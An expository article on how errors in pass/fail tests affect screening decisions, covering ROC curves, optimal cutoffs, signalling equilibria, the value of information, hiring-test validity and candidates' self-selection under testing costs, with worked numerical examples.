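# How errors in pass/fail tests weaken selection and the credibility of a posted cutoff

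## What a pass/fail test with errors is

A pass/fail test sorts people or firms, called *candidates*, into two groups by comparing their scores with a cutoff. The *screener* sets the test and acts on the result, and may be an employer, a regulator, an auditor, or the owner of an algorithm. The screener cannot directly see which candidates it should accept, so it accepts those who score at or above the cutoff. An *able* candidate is one the screener would accept if it knew the truth, and an *unable* candidate is one it would reject. In a compliance inspection, for example, a firm that follows the rules is able and a firm that breaks them is unable.

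Errors arise because the scores of the two groups a test is meant to separate overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with a simplified test for the eye disease glaucoma. In their example, pressure readings run from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cutoff in that range misclassifies some eyes. They list other problems with the same structure, including predicting whether an applicant will succeed and deciding whether a tax return justifies an audit.

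### The four outcomes

Two kinds of candidate and two possible results make four outcomes.

| | Able candidate | Unable candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | True pass, probability T | False pass, probability F |
| **Fails** | False fail, probability 1 − T | True fail, probability 1 − F |

The *true pass rate* T is the chance that an able candidate passes, and the *false pass rate* F is the chance that an unable one does. Every candidate either passes or fails, so T and F describe the test completely. The difference T − F, the *pass-rate gap*, measures how much being able raises the chance of passing. If the gap is zero, the result carries no information about whether a candidate is able.

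T and F are shares of a column, and confusing them with shares of a row can make the same test look excellent or dreadful. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, has figures of both kinds for the filters that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to stop returns filed by identity thieves. Of the returns that the filters stopped in the 2024 processing year, 52% were legitimate. The 2.4 million legitimate returns stopped that year were 1.4% of the 163.5 million filed. The false fail rate is close to 1.4% as long as fraudulent returns are a small part of the total. The 52% figure is so much higher because honest filers vastly outnumber thieves, so even a small fraction of their returns can make up half of those stopped.

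The terms "false pass" and "false fail" are clearer than "false positive", which has opposite meanings in different fields. In hiring, a positive result means that the candidate passed, so a false positive is a false pass. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *The Importance of Selection Decisions* defines it as "a hired failure", and Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, use the term for a good test result from a low-productivity worker. In audits and detection, a positive result means that the test flagged someone, so a false positive is a false fail. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) uses the term for a human-written text that the detector classifies as machine-made.

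### Moving the cutoff and improving the test

A screener can change its errors by moving the cutoff or by using a better test. Suppose unable candidates score 50 on average and able candidates score 60, and luck on the day scatters each group's scores around its average in a bell curve. The random part of a score is its *noise*. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 points on one test and 5 on a better one.

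| Cutoff | Noisier test (10 points) | Better test (5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | T = 84%, F = 50% | T = 98%, F = 50% |
| 55 | T = 69%, F = 31% | T = 84%, F = 16% |
| 60 | T = 50%, F = 16% | T = 50%, F = 2% |

Down the middle column, a stricter cutoff lowers false passes from 50% to 16% of the unable but raises false fails from 16% to 50% of the able. On a graph with F along the bottom and T up the side, those three pairs lie on an arc. It starts at the lower left corner, where the cutoff is so high that nobody passes, and ends at the upper right, where everybody does. This arc is the test's *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic"). Analysts first used such curves to judge how well Second World War radar told enemy planes from random interference, according to Swets, Dawes and Monahan's magazine article *Better Decisions through Science* (2000).

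Changing the cutoff moves the screener along the curve. Halving the noise, which doubles the *precision* of the score, lifts the whole curve. At a false pass rate of 16%, it raises the share of able candidates who pass from 50% to 84%. A common summary of accuracy is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen able candidate outscores a randomly chosen unable one. Halving the noise raises this area from 76% to 92%. A useless test, with T equal to F at every cutoff, traces the diagonal and has an area of 50%.

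A tough test is not necessarily accurate, and a single pair of error rates cannot show which of two tests is better. In a mammography example, Swets and colleagues suppose that a radiologist who orders further examination at a 5% probability of cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and also flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a 2% probability, the figures rise to 95 and 50. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal spread, one test used at two cutoffs would produce almost exactly these rates, so the radiologist has only become more willing to order further examination.

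The tax filters show how many more legitimate returns such a move can stop. TIGTA found that after the IRS extended some of the filters to a class of returns they had previously skipped, the number stopped in that class rose from 78,000 to 263,000 in a year, and the legitimate share of those stopped rose from 22% to 50%. The number of legitimate returns stopped therefore rose from roughly 17,000 to 131,000, while the number of other returns stopped only about doubled.

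The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Jabarian and Imas judged AI-text detectors at different settings, including the threshold that maximises the pass-rate gap, according to BFI's research brief on their study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They also propose a "policy cap". As Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes it, an institution first decides what rate of false accusations it will tolerate, uses that limit to set the cutoff, and then checks whether it can accept the number of machine-written texts that the detector misses.

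### When candidates choose what to do

So far the candidates have been passive, but people decide whether to study, apply, comply or stay away based on what they expect the screener to do. Those choices can reveal something about them before anyone reads a score. In the standard account, *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considers an employer who cannot observe productivity but observes schooling without error.

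In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Schooling adds nothing to what either produces. An amount y of schooling costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2, counting both effort and money. Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least y\* of schooling are able and the rest are not, and so pays them 2 and 1 respectively. Workers then have no reason to choose any amount other than zero or y\*. A less able worker chooses zero if 1 is greater than 2 − y\*, which requires y\* above 1. An able worker chooses y\* if 2 − y\*/2 is greater than 1, which requires y\* below 2. So for any y\* between 1 and 2, only able workers get schooling, and the employer's belief is correct.

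In this outcome, called *separation*, able and unable candidates choose different actions, so their choices reveal their ability. Separation depends entirely on the difference in costs. If schooling cost everyone y, then y\* would have to be both above 1 to keep the less able out and below 1 to draw the able in. Raising y\* within the range doesn't sort people any better and only increases the cost to the able.

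Separation is also an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently and what the screener observes agrees with what it believed. Spence's market has many equilibria, and in some of them schooling tells the employer nothing about ability. Suppose 30% of workers are able, so that the average worker produces 1.3, and y\* is 1.5. Separation is possible at that level. But if the employer regards people without schooling as an average mix and pays them 1.3, nobody studies, because an able worker who did would net only 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The employer never meets an educated worker, so it has no reason to revise its opinion of them. This is *pooling*, in which all candidates choose the same action and the choice reveals nothing. Candidates can also pool by all getting the schooling. If y\* is 0.2 and the wage is 1.3 for the educated and 1 for everyone else, both groups are better off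 studying, so the schooling requirement screens out nobody.

*Partial separation* lies between the two: able candidates act one way, and some but not all of the unable imitate them. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, a survey of the theory, allow for such cases by letting some types randomise between an action that reveals their type and one that other types also take. Spence's numbers produce one at y\* = 0.6. If all 30 able workers in a group of 100 study, along with 20 of the 70 less able, the educated group is 60% able and each member earns 1.6. A less able worker nets 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 by studying, the same as the wage without schooling, and so has no reason to switch. An able worker nets 1.3 and so prefers to study.

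If we treat schooling as a test, its false pass rate is 29% because of those 20 imitators, even though the employer measures schooling perfectly. An imperfect test adds a second source of error, because some people pass by luck without trying to imitate, and others fail by bad luck though they had no need to imitate. The two sources also interact, since the amount of luck in the score changes how much people gain by imitating. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study a screener who approves or rejects candidates based on a noisy score. When precision is high, they find two equilibria of the kinds just described. In one, nobody makes an effort and the screener rejects everybody. In the other, all the good candidates and some of the bad ones make an effort.

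### Posting a cutoff and keeping to it

In Spence's market, the cutoff y\* exists only in the employer's beliefs, and workers respond to the wages those beliefs produce. Many real screeners move first. A licensing board, for example, publishes its pass mark, and candidates then decide whether to prepare. Economists often call the first arrangement signalling and the second screening, and the order of moves affects what theory can predict. Weiss (1995), in *Human Capital vs. Signalling Explanations of Wages*, notes that signalling models often have several equilibria, while screening models may have none.

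A *posted cutoff* is a pass mark that the screener announces before candidates decide what to do. Screeners can choose not to post one. The IRS keeps details of its fraud filters from the public, and TIGTA blacked out the relevant criteria in its published audit. An announcement alone does not bind the screener. *Commitment* is the screener's ability to keep to the posted cutoff even when it would rather depart from it after seeing the scores. A law, an outside examiner or a reputation worth protecting might provide that ability. Without it, candidates have to work out which scores the screener will want to accept, and the posted cutoff matters only if it agrees with the answer. In Si and Zhou's model, a more precise test always helps a screener who can commit to a standard but can hurt one who cannot.

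### A running example

In a simple numerical example of these effects, 30% of candidates are able. Accepting an able candidate is worth +1 to the screener, accepting an unable one −1, and rejecting anyone 0. The test misjudges able and unable candidates with the same probability e, so T = 1 − e, F = e and the pass-rate gap is 1 − 2e. The error e ranges from 0, a perfect test, to one half, a coin toss. The bell-curve tests above fit this pattern when the cutoff is 55, halfway between the two averages, with e equal to 31% for the noisier test and 16% for the better one. Using one number for both kinds of error leaves out the trade-off between strictness and leniency, but it gives "more error" a single meaning.

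With e = 0.1 and 100 candidates who all take the test, the outcomes are:

| | 30 able | 70 unable |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 27 | 7 |
| **Fail** | 3 | 63 |

For a fixed group of candidates, we can work out whom such a test selects by counting. The value of those selections depends on what the screener would have done without the test. Here the screener would have accepted nobody, because accepting all 100 candidates would gain 30 and lose 70.

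The group of candidates need not stay fixed, however. When the test requires a fee or a month of preparation, each candidate weighs that burden against the chance of passing, which errors lower for the able and raise for the unable. So e also affects who takes the test and who bothers to become able or to comply.

Candidates may doubt that the screener will enforce the cutoff. Suppose the cost keeps every unable candidate away, so that only the 30 able ones take the test, and three of them fail by bad luck. The screener knows that everyone who took the test is able, so it would gain +1 from each of the three by waiving the pass mark. If candidates expect it to do so, failing no longer has any consequence, and the unable have no reason to fear the test.

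## What a noisy test is worth when candidates do not react

Suppose for now that all 100 candidates take the test however inaccurate it is, and that its inaccuracy doesn't change how much they prepare. The *value of the test* is then the screener's expected gain from its best decision using the results, minus its expected gain from its best decision without them.

### When a pass should change the decision

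Let p be the share of candidates who are able, g the gain from accepting an able one and l the loss from accepting an unable one. A fraction pT of all candidates are able and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)F are unable and pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who passed is able is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Accepting that person pays if this chance times g exceeds the remaining chance times l. Rearranged, the condition is

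T/F > (1 − p)l / (pg).

The left side is the *likelihood ratio* of a pass, which is how many times more likely an able candidate is to pass than an unable one. The right side depends only on the mix of candidates and the stakes. In the running example it is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the likelihood ratio is lower than the right side, the screener should reject even those who pass. It would have rejected them without the test, so the test is worth nothing to the screener, even though the results carry information.

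A screener that accepts everyone who passes gains pTg − (1 − p)Fl per candidate. In the running example this is 0.3(1 − e) − 0.7e = 0.30 − e. A perfect test is worth 0.30 per candidate, and a test with e = 0.10 is worth 0.20, because out of 100 candidates it passes 27 able ones and 7 unable ones. At e = 0.30, 21 able and 21 unable candidates pass, so accepting them gains nothing. The test is still far from a coin toss at that point, since able candidates pass 70% of the time and unable ones only 30%.

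Counting correct decisions gives the same answer. Rejecting everyone gives the correct decision for 70 of the 100 candidates, and so does following a test that errs 30% of the time. Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this point to clinical psychologists in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the *base rates* alone (the share of each kind of person in the population).

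This standard gets harder to meet as able candidates become rarer. If 5 in 100 are able, a test with a 10% error rate passes 4.5 able candidates and 9.5 unable ones on average. It classifies 90% of people correctly, but rejecting everyone would be correct 95% of the time. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen had also noticed their colleagues treating T as the chance that a person who passes is able. In the example above, T is 90% and that chance is 32%.

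When most candidates are able, the screener would accept everyone without a test, so the test has value only if a fail leads to a rejection. With 70% able and equal stakes, the value is again 0.30 − e. The test has value at every error rate below 50% only when there are as many able candidates as unable ones.

### Choosing the cutoff

So far the cutoff has been fixed. The noisier of the two bell-curve tests described earlier has an error rate of 31% at a cutoff of 55, which makes it just barely worthless by the formula above. A screener that can move the cutoff can still gain something from using it.

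Let d be the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the noise. With averages of 50 and 60, d is 1 for the noisier test and 2 for the better one. If we measure scores in units of noise above the unable average, unable scores have mean 0, able scores have mean d, and both have variance 1. The likelihood ratio of a particular score x is then exp(dx − d²/2), which rises with x. The screener should accept every score whose likelihood ratio exceeds 2.33, so the best cutoff is

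x\* = d/2 + ln(2.33)/d.

The first term is the midpoint between the averages. The second raises the cutoff because able candidates are scarce, and it grows as the test becomes less accurate.

| Noise | d | Best cutoff | T | F | Value at best cutoff | Value at cutoff of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 57 | 72% | 8% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 10 points | 1 | 63 | 36% | 9% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20 points | 0.5 | 89 | 7% | 3% | 0.004 | 0 |

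Judging a noisy test by the quality of the people accepted would miss most of the damage, because noise reduces their number much more than their quality. As the noise doubles and then doubles again, the share of accepted candidates who are able falls from 80% to 64% and then 55%, while the number accepted falls from 27 in every 100 candidates to 17 and then 4. With 10 points of noise, the best cutoff is above the average score of able candidates, so most of them fail.

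The ROC curve shows why this cutoff is the best one. On its graph, points that give the screener equal payoffs lie on a straight line with slope (1 − p)l/(pg), here 2.33, and higher lines mean higher payoffs. The slope of the ROC curve at each cutoff is the likelihood ratio of the score at that cutoff. Lowering the cutoff helps while the curve is steeper than these lines, because it lets in enough able candidates to make up for the unable ones, but does harm once the curve is flatter. The best cutoff is therefore the point where the curve is tangent to the highest line it reaches.

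The same picture shows why the value of a fixed test reaches zero while that of an adjustable one only approaches it. The payoff is zero along the line through the lower left corner, where the screener accepts nobody. A fixed test is a single point, which slides towards the middle of the diagonal as error grows and crosses the zero line at e = 0.30. A bell-curve test has a whole curve. Whenever d is above zero, a high enough score is overwhelming evidence of ability, so the curve leaves the corner vertically and some part of it, however thin, lies above the line. This depends on scores having no ceiling. On a ten-question quiz, even full marks might have a likelihood ratio below 2.33, and then no cutoff would be better than accepting nobody.

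The tangency can also be used in reverse, to infer a screener's stakes from its cutoff. Curtis (1967), in *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*, did something similar for the US Navy's technical schools, calculating gains and losses on the assumption that the schools' existing cutoffs were the best possible. By this method, the tests were worth much more to the Navy than one would expect from their correlations with results at the schools. That assumption is generous because it rules out the possibility that a school had misplaced its cutoff. Also, the best cutoff for sorting a fixed group may not be the one that best motivates people to prepare or comply.

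### What "more informative" means

A larger e or a smaller d can only reduce the value of a test. To compare tests that differ in other ways, we need a more general definition of informativeness, and the usual one comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Under this definition, which Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) explain in *Information Validates the Prior*, one test is more informative than another if we could reproduce the second test's results by scrambling the first's in a way that does not depend on the truth. For instance, reversing a random quarter of the results of a test with e = 0.10 gives a test with e = 0.30.

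Blackwell proved in 1953 that a test is more informative in this sense exactly when it is at least as valuable for every decision. When candidates are either able or unable, this is equivalent to its ROC curve never lying below the other test's. A screener facing a fixed group of candidates therefore never loses by switching to a more informative test, whatever the screener's stakes or the share of able candidates.

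Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked this way. The better bell-curve test is strict if its cutoff is fixed at 60 (T = 50%, F = 2.3%) and lenient if it is fixed at 50 (T = 97.7%, F = 50%). When 30% of candidates are able, the strict test is worth 0.13 and the lenient one is worth nothing. When 70% are able, the lenient test is worth 0.13 and the strict one is worth nothing.

A second ordering, due to the statistician Erich Lehmann, ranks more pairs of tests than Blackwell's because it covers fewer decisions. It applies when a higher score is evidence of more ability and the screener prefers candidates with more ability. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart 2026) defines it for pass/fail tests when ability has many levels. One test is more *accurate* than another if, for any two levels, passing it is stronger evidence for the higher level and failing it is stronger evidence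 for the lower. With only two kinds of candidate, this ranks pass/fail tests exactly as Blackwell's definition does.

Hancart distinguishes accuracy from *difficulty*. On a more difficult test, a pass is stronger evidence of ability but a fail is weaker evidence against it. The strict test above is more difficult than the lenient one in this sense. Able candidates are 22 times as likely as unable ones to pass the strict test, but only twice as likely to pass the lenient one. They are half as likely as unable candidates to fail the strict test, and about a twentieth as likely to fail the lenient one.

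### The first small amount of information

In the table of cutoffs, halving d from 2 to 1 cuts the test's value to less than a third, and halving d again cuts the remaining value to less than a tenth. At d = 0.25 the value is about 0.00001. The first improvements to a useless test therefore add almost no value.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this kind in 1984, which Chade and Schlee (2001) restate in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. In the original version, the marginal value of the first small amount of information is zero under three conditions. First, there are finitely many possible truths and results. Second, the probabilities of the results change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. Third, the best response to each result starts at the single action that is best with no information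 and moves away from it continuously. A slightly informative result then changes the screener's beliefs, and therefore its action, only slightly, and a slight departure from an action that was already best gains almost nothing. When the only choices are to accept or reject, a slightly informative result does not change the action at all.

As a result, Chade and Schlee note, nobody buys information in small quantities. Suppose that the screener in the running example starts with a coin toss and pays half a point for every percentage point by which it reduces e, on a scale where accepting an able candidate is worth 100 points. Reducing e from 50% to 30% costs 10 points and returns nothing, while reducing it to zero costs 25 points and returns 30, so the screener should buy a perfect test. If the price rose above 0.6 points, it should buy nothing, and there is no price at which it should buy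 a mediocre test.

The result does not hold when the screener is undecided to begin with, because a small change in its beliefs can then reverse its decision. The test with d = 0.5, worth 0.004 when 30% of candidates are able, is worth 0.10 when half of them are. The result also does not hold for a test that rarely gives a useful result but is conclusive when it does. A test that passes 1% of able candidates and no unable ones is worth 0.003, and one that passes 2% is worth 0.006. The value rises from zero in proportion to the share of able candidates who pass.

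The result also depends on how we measure information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. If we count independent observations instead, each extra one can be worth more than the last, as in a case Chade and Schlee construct. Weak tests are therefore not always worthless, but they are poor value for a screener who has nearly decided and cannot expect any single result to change the decision.

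### The tradition in personnel selection

Psychologists who study hiring usually describe a test by its *validity*, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. Zero means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Experts have disagreed about how to interpret the number. Curtis reports that a test with a validity of 0.50 predicts 13% better than chance by one traditional index and accounts for 25% of the variation in performance by another. The psychologist Hubert Brogden interpreted the same validity to mean that the test delivers 50% of the improvement that a perfect test would.

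Curtis objects to all three because validity leaves out the share of applicants hired, the base rate, and the gains and losses from the employer's decisions. Taylor and Russell's 1939 tables, which Curtis partly reprints, account for the first two. The tables assume that scores and performance follow bell curves and that the employer counts everyone above some level of performance as satisfactory. Each entry gives the share of hired workers who are satisfactory. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the documentation for the software package personnelSelectionUtility, points out that this is the chance that someone who passed is able, the same quantity that Bayes' rule gave above.

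The entry for a base rate of 30%, with half of all applicants hired and a validity of 0.50, is 44%. Out of 100 applicants, the employer hires 50, of whom 22 are satisfactory and 28 are not. T is therefore 22/30, or 73%, and F is 28/70, or 40%. Their ratio is 1.8, below 2.33, so at the running example's stakes the employer would do better to hire nobody. Taylor and Russell nevertheless credit the test with an improvement of 14 percentage points, from 30% to 44%.

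Both conclusions are correct, because they compare the test with different alternatives. Taylor and Russell's employer must fill 50 posts and, without the test, would fill them at random, hiring 15 satisfactory workers and 35 unsatisfactory ones. Any test with positive validity improves on that. An employer who can leave posts empty needs a test good enough to make hiring better than not hiring.

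The share hired matters just as much. With a base rate of 50% and the same validity of 0.50, 88% of those hired are satisfactory if the employer takes the top 5% of applicants, but only 52% if it takes the top 95%. The tables do not show how many satisfactory applicants a choosy employer turns away. In an example from personnelSelectionUtility, half the applicants are satisfactory, the validity is 0.35 and the employer hires the top fifth. Seventy per cent of those hired are satisfactory, but the employer has turned away 72% of the satisfactory applicants.

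### How accurate hiring tests are

For two decades, the standard source on validity was a summary that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of the accepted figures were considerably too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the two groups of estimates side by side, and some of them are:

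| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

These are averages, and validity varies a good deal between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that structured interviews, the method with the highest average, have a validity below 0.18 in about a tenth of settings.

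The disagreement is over how to account for applicants whose job performance is never observed. Employers see how well people perform only after hiring them. If the people hired have more similar test scores than the applicants did, the correlation between scores and performance among them understates the test's validity. Researchers correct for this *range restriction* by scaling the correlation up. They usually estimated the size of the correction from studies that had tested applicants, then applied it to all studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whose employers had almost never used the test to hire them. Sackett and colleagues argue that restriction in those studies is usually small, so the standard correction was too large. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound estimate of the restriction.

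In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) reply that not knowing the amount of restriction is no reason to treat it as zero. They see no compelling evidence that the amount differs between the two kinds of study, and they cite earlier research in which the spread of cognitive test scores among employees was only about 70% of the spread among applicants. They would estimate the missing spread from national data on applicants, adjusted downwards. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues answer that they endorse correction when the necessary information exists, but that the original studies often do not report how the employer chose its staff.

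Newer data favour the lower figures, at least for hiring today. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and found an average validity for cognitive ability of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, analysed 649 validity figures from four periods and found a steep fall over time, with or without corrections. They attribute the fall to education. Employers increasingly require degrees, so applicants for a given job are already similar, which leaves fewer differences for a test to detect. They also find that corrections based on national data are too large, and that the appropriate correction is now minimal in about three-quarters of cases.

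This explanation differs from the one Sackett and colleagues gave, and it doesn't show that the older figures were wrong for applicants at the time. It also hasn't ended the argument, since Oh co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025).

In Taylor and Russell's tables, if half the applicants are satisfactory and the employer hires the top fifth, 78% of those hired are satisfactory at a validity of 0.50, 67% at 0.30 and 61% at 0.20. The difference is smaller for employers who combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common methods and got 0.51 with the older figures and 0.47 with their own.

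## Who chooses to take the test

Suppose that taking the test costs a candidate c in money, time or preparation, that passing brings a reward R, such as the value of a job or a licence, and that failing brings nothing. If candidates know whether they are able, an able candidate expects to win TR by taking the test and an unable one expects FR. Only the able apply when

FR < c ≤ TR.

In Spence's market, separation depended on schooling costing able workers less. Here the test costs everyone the same, and the able apply because they are more likely to pass. The two groups separate only when the cost falls within a range of width (T − F)R, so a smaller gap in pass rates leaves less room for error in setting the cost.

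Test errors can break this condition in two ways. False passes raise FR, and the unable start applying once it reaches c. False fails lower TR, and the able stop applying once it drops below c. In the running example, where T = 1 − e and F = e, the cost c determines which happens. If c is less than half of R, the unable enter when e reaches c/R, and if c is more than half of R, the able leave when e exceeds 1 − c/R. For example, nobody applies when c is 0.8R and e is 25%.

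### What the screener loses when the unable apply

Let c be 0.2R, and let it represent a loss to the candidate that benefits nobody else, such as time spent travelling and sitting the test. The screener accepts everyone who passes. While e is below 0.20, only the 30 able candidates apply, so the screener's payoff, averaged over all 100 candidates, is 0.30(1 − e). When e reaches 0.20, the other 70 also apply, and the payoff becomes 0.30 − e, the same as when everyone had to take the test.

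| Error e | Payoff if everyone takes the test | Payoff if candidates choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Just under 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

As e rises from zero to just under 0.20, the screener loses 0.06, because six of the 30 able candidates fail. With a tiny further increase, the 70 unable candidates also apply, and the screener loses another 0.14 because 14 of them pass. The loss of self-selection therefore does more than twice as much damage as all the errors up to that point. The unable candidates gain almost nothing by applying. At e = 0.21, each pays 0.2R for an expected reward of 0.21R, a net gain of 0.01R.

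The drop is this sudden only because everyone faces the same cost. If costs were spread evenly between 0.1R and 0.3R, the unable candidates with the lowest costs would enter first, and the screener's payoff would fall from 0.27 at e = 0.10 to 0.17 at e = 0.20 and zero at e = 0.30. It would still fall faster over this range than if everyone had to take the test.

### Setting the cutoff to keep the unable away

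A screener that can move its cutoff can avoid the drop by keeping the false pass rate at or just below c/R. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derives this rule for approving new drugs. A company can profit from approval even if it knows its drug does not work, so it may pay for a clinical trial hoping for a lucky result. Tetenov shows that a regulator guarding against the worst case should set F equal to the cost of the trial divided by the company's gain from approval of an ineffective drug. If a trial costs a twentieth of that gain, F should be 5%.

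For the bell-curve tests, with c again at 0.2R, the rule sets the cutoff where 20% of unable candidates would pass if they applied. Applying would then only break even for them, and we can assume that they stay away.

| Noise | Best cutoff if everyone takes the test | Value | Cutoff that keeps the unable away | T | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 57 | 0.16 | 54 | 88% | 0.26 |
| 10 points | 63 | 0.05 | 58 | 56% | 0.17 |
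| 20 points | 89 | 0.004 | 67 | 37% | 0.11 |

Cutoffs that deter unable candidates are more lenient than those for a captive group. With a captive group, the screener has to weed out unable candidates who are already there. When candidates choose whether to take the test, the screener only has to make the gamble unattractive to the unable ones. Even the noisiest test, which is almost worthless for sorting a captive group, has substantial value in this case. However, it also fails 63% of the able candidates who paid to take it, and the screener would again be tempted to waive the pass mark for them.

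### Raising the price of failure

A screener who can set the cost of the test can separate able from unable candidates at any error rate e below 0.5. Any cost between eR and (1 − e)R deters the unable and attracts the able. At e = 0.45, a cost of R/2 gives the screener a payoff of 0.165 from a test that would be worthless if everyone took it. Even at the lowest cost that deters the unable, however, an able candidate's expected gain is only (1 − 2e)R, or a tenth of the reward when e is 0.45.

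A penalty for failing can cost able candidates much less than a fee, because they rarely fail. If the cutoff on the bell-curve test with 10 points of noise were lowered to 30, far below both groups' averages, only 0.13% of able candidates would fail, compared with 2.3% of unable ones. A penalty of 43R would then be just enough to deter the unable, and would cost an able candidate 0.06R on average. Almost every able candidate would pass, so the screener would earn nearly the full 0.30. With a cutoff of 20 and a penalty of 740R, the average cost to an able candidate would fall to about 0.02R.

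The economist James Mirrlees had studied the limiting case, in which the fine is infinite. Nalebuff and Scharfstein (1987), in *Testing in Models of Asymmetric Information*, generalise his result by giving conditions under which testing leads a competitive labour market to the outcome it would reach if employers could see ability directly. In the example, huge fines work because a very low score on a bell-curve test is overwhelming evidence that a candidate lacks ability. If able candidates often got the worst possible score, they would often pay the fine too.

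Retests are another remedy, although they might seem to favour weaker candidates. *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) lets candidates take a test as often as they like, paying c each time and submitting only the results they choose. A candidate who found the first attempt worth paying for will also find the next one worth it, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the chance of passing is no lower. Each candidate therefore either never takes the test or keeps retaking it until accepted.

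Someone who passes with probability q needs 1/q attempts on average, so the expected total cost is c/q. This is less than R exactly when c is less than qR, so the condition for applying is essentially the same as before, but every able candidate now passes eventually. With e = 0.10 and c = 0.2R, the screener earns 0.30 instead of 0.27, and an able candidate's expected cost rises only from 0.20R to 0.22R.

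Zhang and colleagues prove that a screener who controls the cost can sort candidates perfectly in this way whenever the two groups' score distributions differ at all. If one good result is enough to be accepted, the lowest expected cost to an able candidate is R divided by the likelihood ratio of the most favourable result. In the running example, this cost is 0.11R at e = 0.10 and 0.82R at e = 0.45.

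They also find a perfectly accurate rule under which nobody takes more than two tests. The screener accepts anyone who passes the first test and anyone who takes a second, whatever the result. The second test only adds a cost, which unable candidates are more likely to face. At e = 0.45 and a cost of 0.67R per test, an able candidate expects to pay 0.97R and an unable one 1.04R, so only able candidates apply. If the screener instead had everyone take the same number of tests, the number needed would grow with the inverse square of the largest achievable gap in pass rates, and the screener would still make mistakes.

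### Obstacles to using cost as a screen

These remedies are hard to apply because few applicants could pay 43 times the value of a job, and the screener often does not control the cost. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each attempt costs 0.9R, able candidates are equally likely to score high or low, and unable ones always score low. A high score proves ability, yet no rule based on these scores can sort the candidates perfectly. If the screener accepts only high scores, an able candidate needs two attempts on average, which cost more than the reward R. If the screener also accepts low scores, everyone applies and gets in.

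A lottery solves this problem. If the screener accepts every high score and a random 85% of low ones, an able candidate has a 92.5% chance of acceptance on each attempt and an unable one has an 85% chance. At a cost of 0.9R, only able candidates then find the test worth taking. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough random variation in the results, perfect sorting is possible at any fixed cost below R. But an institution may find it hard to defend drawing lots among people with the same score.

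A test can also deter the best candidates more than weaker ones. Angrist and Guryan (2003), in *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, describe a worker who could earn w as a teacher or wᵢ elsewhere, and who passes the certification test with probability pᵢ. If the worker is indifferent to risk, applying is worthwhile when the expected gain, pᵢ(w − wᵢ), is at least the cost of applying, c. Better candidates are more likely to pass, but they gain less from passing because they could earn more elsewhere. If c is mainly time spent preparing, it is also higher for them, because their time is worth more. Angrist and Guryan found that testing requirements in US states raised teachers' pay without improving the quality of new teachers, as measured by educational background, which is a rough guide to how well someone teaches.

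*The Selection of Talent*, a field experiment in Ethiopia, found that a small payment for applying attracted more talented applicants to a job. The researchers estimate that applying was expensive for jobseekers, and more so for the more able. They attribute this difference to selection over time, which would arise if able people who can apply cheaply soon find work and leave the pool. In such a market, an employer that raised the cost of applying would drive away the most able candidates.

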